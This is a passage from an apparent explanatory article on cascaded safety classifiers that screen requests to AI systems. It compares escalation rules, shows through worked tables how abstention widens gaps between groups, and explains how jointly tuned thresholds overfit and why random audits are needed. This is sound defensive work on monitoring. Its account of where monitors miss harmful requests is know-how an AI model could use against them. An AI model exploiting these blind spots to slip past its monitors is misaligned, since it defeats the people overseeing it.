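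*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2026) applies this idea to safety monitoring. It trains a second probe to predict how much more probability the expensive model will give to the correct label than the first probe does. With up to 35% of items escalated, this method was more accurate than uncertainty-based escalation by 2.8 points with a strong expensive model and 6.6 points with a weak one. The two methods also scored escalated items differently, since the uncertainty method averaged the two scores while the new one replaced the first probe's score with the expensive model's. When both used the same rule, the new method kept its advantage at low and moderate escalation budgets.

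With 20% of all items escalated, escalating by uncertainty sent the strong model 35% of tool-use conversations, where a second opinion helped least on average, and 11% of conversations about online harm, where it helped most. The new method sent 7.5% and 32%, respectively. Its predictions of the benefit were still rough, with a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true benefit.

### Larger gaps between groups

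A confidence threshold can also help some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that abstain when unsure, using five datasets of text and images. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the items raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. On CelebA, where classifiers identified hair color in photographs, abstaining lowered the worst group's accuracy.

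Their explanation uses the margin, which is the classifier's confidence, with a minus sign if its answer is wrong. Suppose each group's margins are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the classifier abstains when its confidence is below 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy on all items | Items answered after abstention | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 34% | 71% |
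| −0.2 | 42% | 33% | 35% |

Abstention lowers accuracy in the last group because the classifier's most confident answers there are usually wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for normal and many other symmetric distributions, raising the threshold increases accuracy that starts above 50% and lowers accuracy that starts below 50%. In a cascade, the first stage's confident errors on such a group never reach the second stage. Whether the final gap between groups also grows depends on how well the second stage handles the items it receives.

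Training the classifier to minimize loss on its worst-performing group gave the groups similar accuracy before any abstention, and abstention then raised accuracy in every group. This method needs group labels for the training data. A developer who doesn't have them for the full dataset can still label a small audit sample by group and check each group's accuracy on the items that the first stage did not escalate.

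### Comparing the corrections

The corrections for cascades address different problems. A random audit removes verification bias from the reported catch rate, but it doesn't change which items the system blocks. Calibrating the second stage on escalated traffic corrects its probabilities for the items it receives. Changing the thresholds or how the system combines scores can reduce classification errors.

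To compare the rules, suppose each of two checks gives harmless requests an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The thresholds keep the combined false alarm rate at 0.1%, except in the second row, where the developer sets each check's false alarm rate to 0.1% and the combined rate falls to 0.0001%.

| Rule | Harmless requests that need the second check | Harmful requests caught |
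|---|---|---|
| First check alone | None | 46% |
| Both must flag, thresholds set separately | 0.1% | 22% |
| Both must flag, thresholds set jointly | 5% | 76% |
| Either can flag | Almost all | 62% |
| Average of both scores for escalated requests | 5% | 85% |
| Average of both scores for all requests | All | 88% |

Setting the thresholds jointly gives most of the improvement, because the second stage removes most false alarms and so the first can use a lower threshold. Averaging the scores also helps, since a very high score on one check can make up for a borderline score on the other. Averaging only on escalated requests keeps most of this benefit while running the second check on just a twentieth of harmless requests. The gain is smaller when the two checks share errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging on all requests catches 65% of harmful requests instead of 88%.

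Averaging the two models' scores can hurt when the second model is much better than the first, because it weakens good corrections as well as bad ones. In tests by Pona and colleagues, averaging protected against a weak second model but lost part of the gain from replacing wrong scores.

Joint tuning also leaves more room for luck to affect the result. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) notes that the best three-stage cascade always does at least as well as the best two-stage one on the data used to set the thresholds, but not necessarily on new data. Pona and colleagues measured the risk for a two-stage system with a target accuracy of at least 80%. When they accepted thresholds that met the target on the sample, the system missed it on new data in 43.6% of 500 trials, compared with 5.6% when they tested the thresholds statistically. With statistical testing, the system escalated 45% of items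 instead of 21%, and in a third of the trials no threshold passed.

Joint tuning and statistical testing both need labels for items the first stage would pass as well as items it would escalate. If all labels come from escalated items, a stricter first stage appears to remove false alarms without missing anything. A developer therefore needs the random audit before choosing thresholds and again after changing them.
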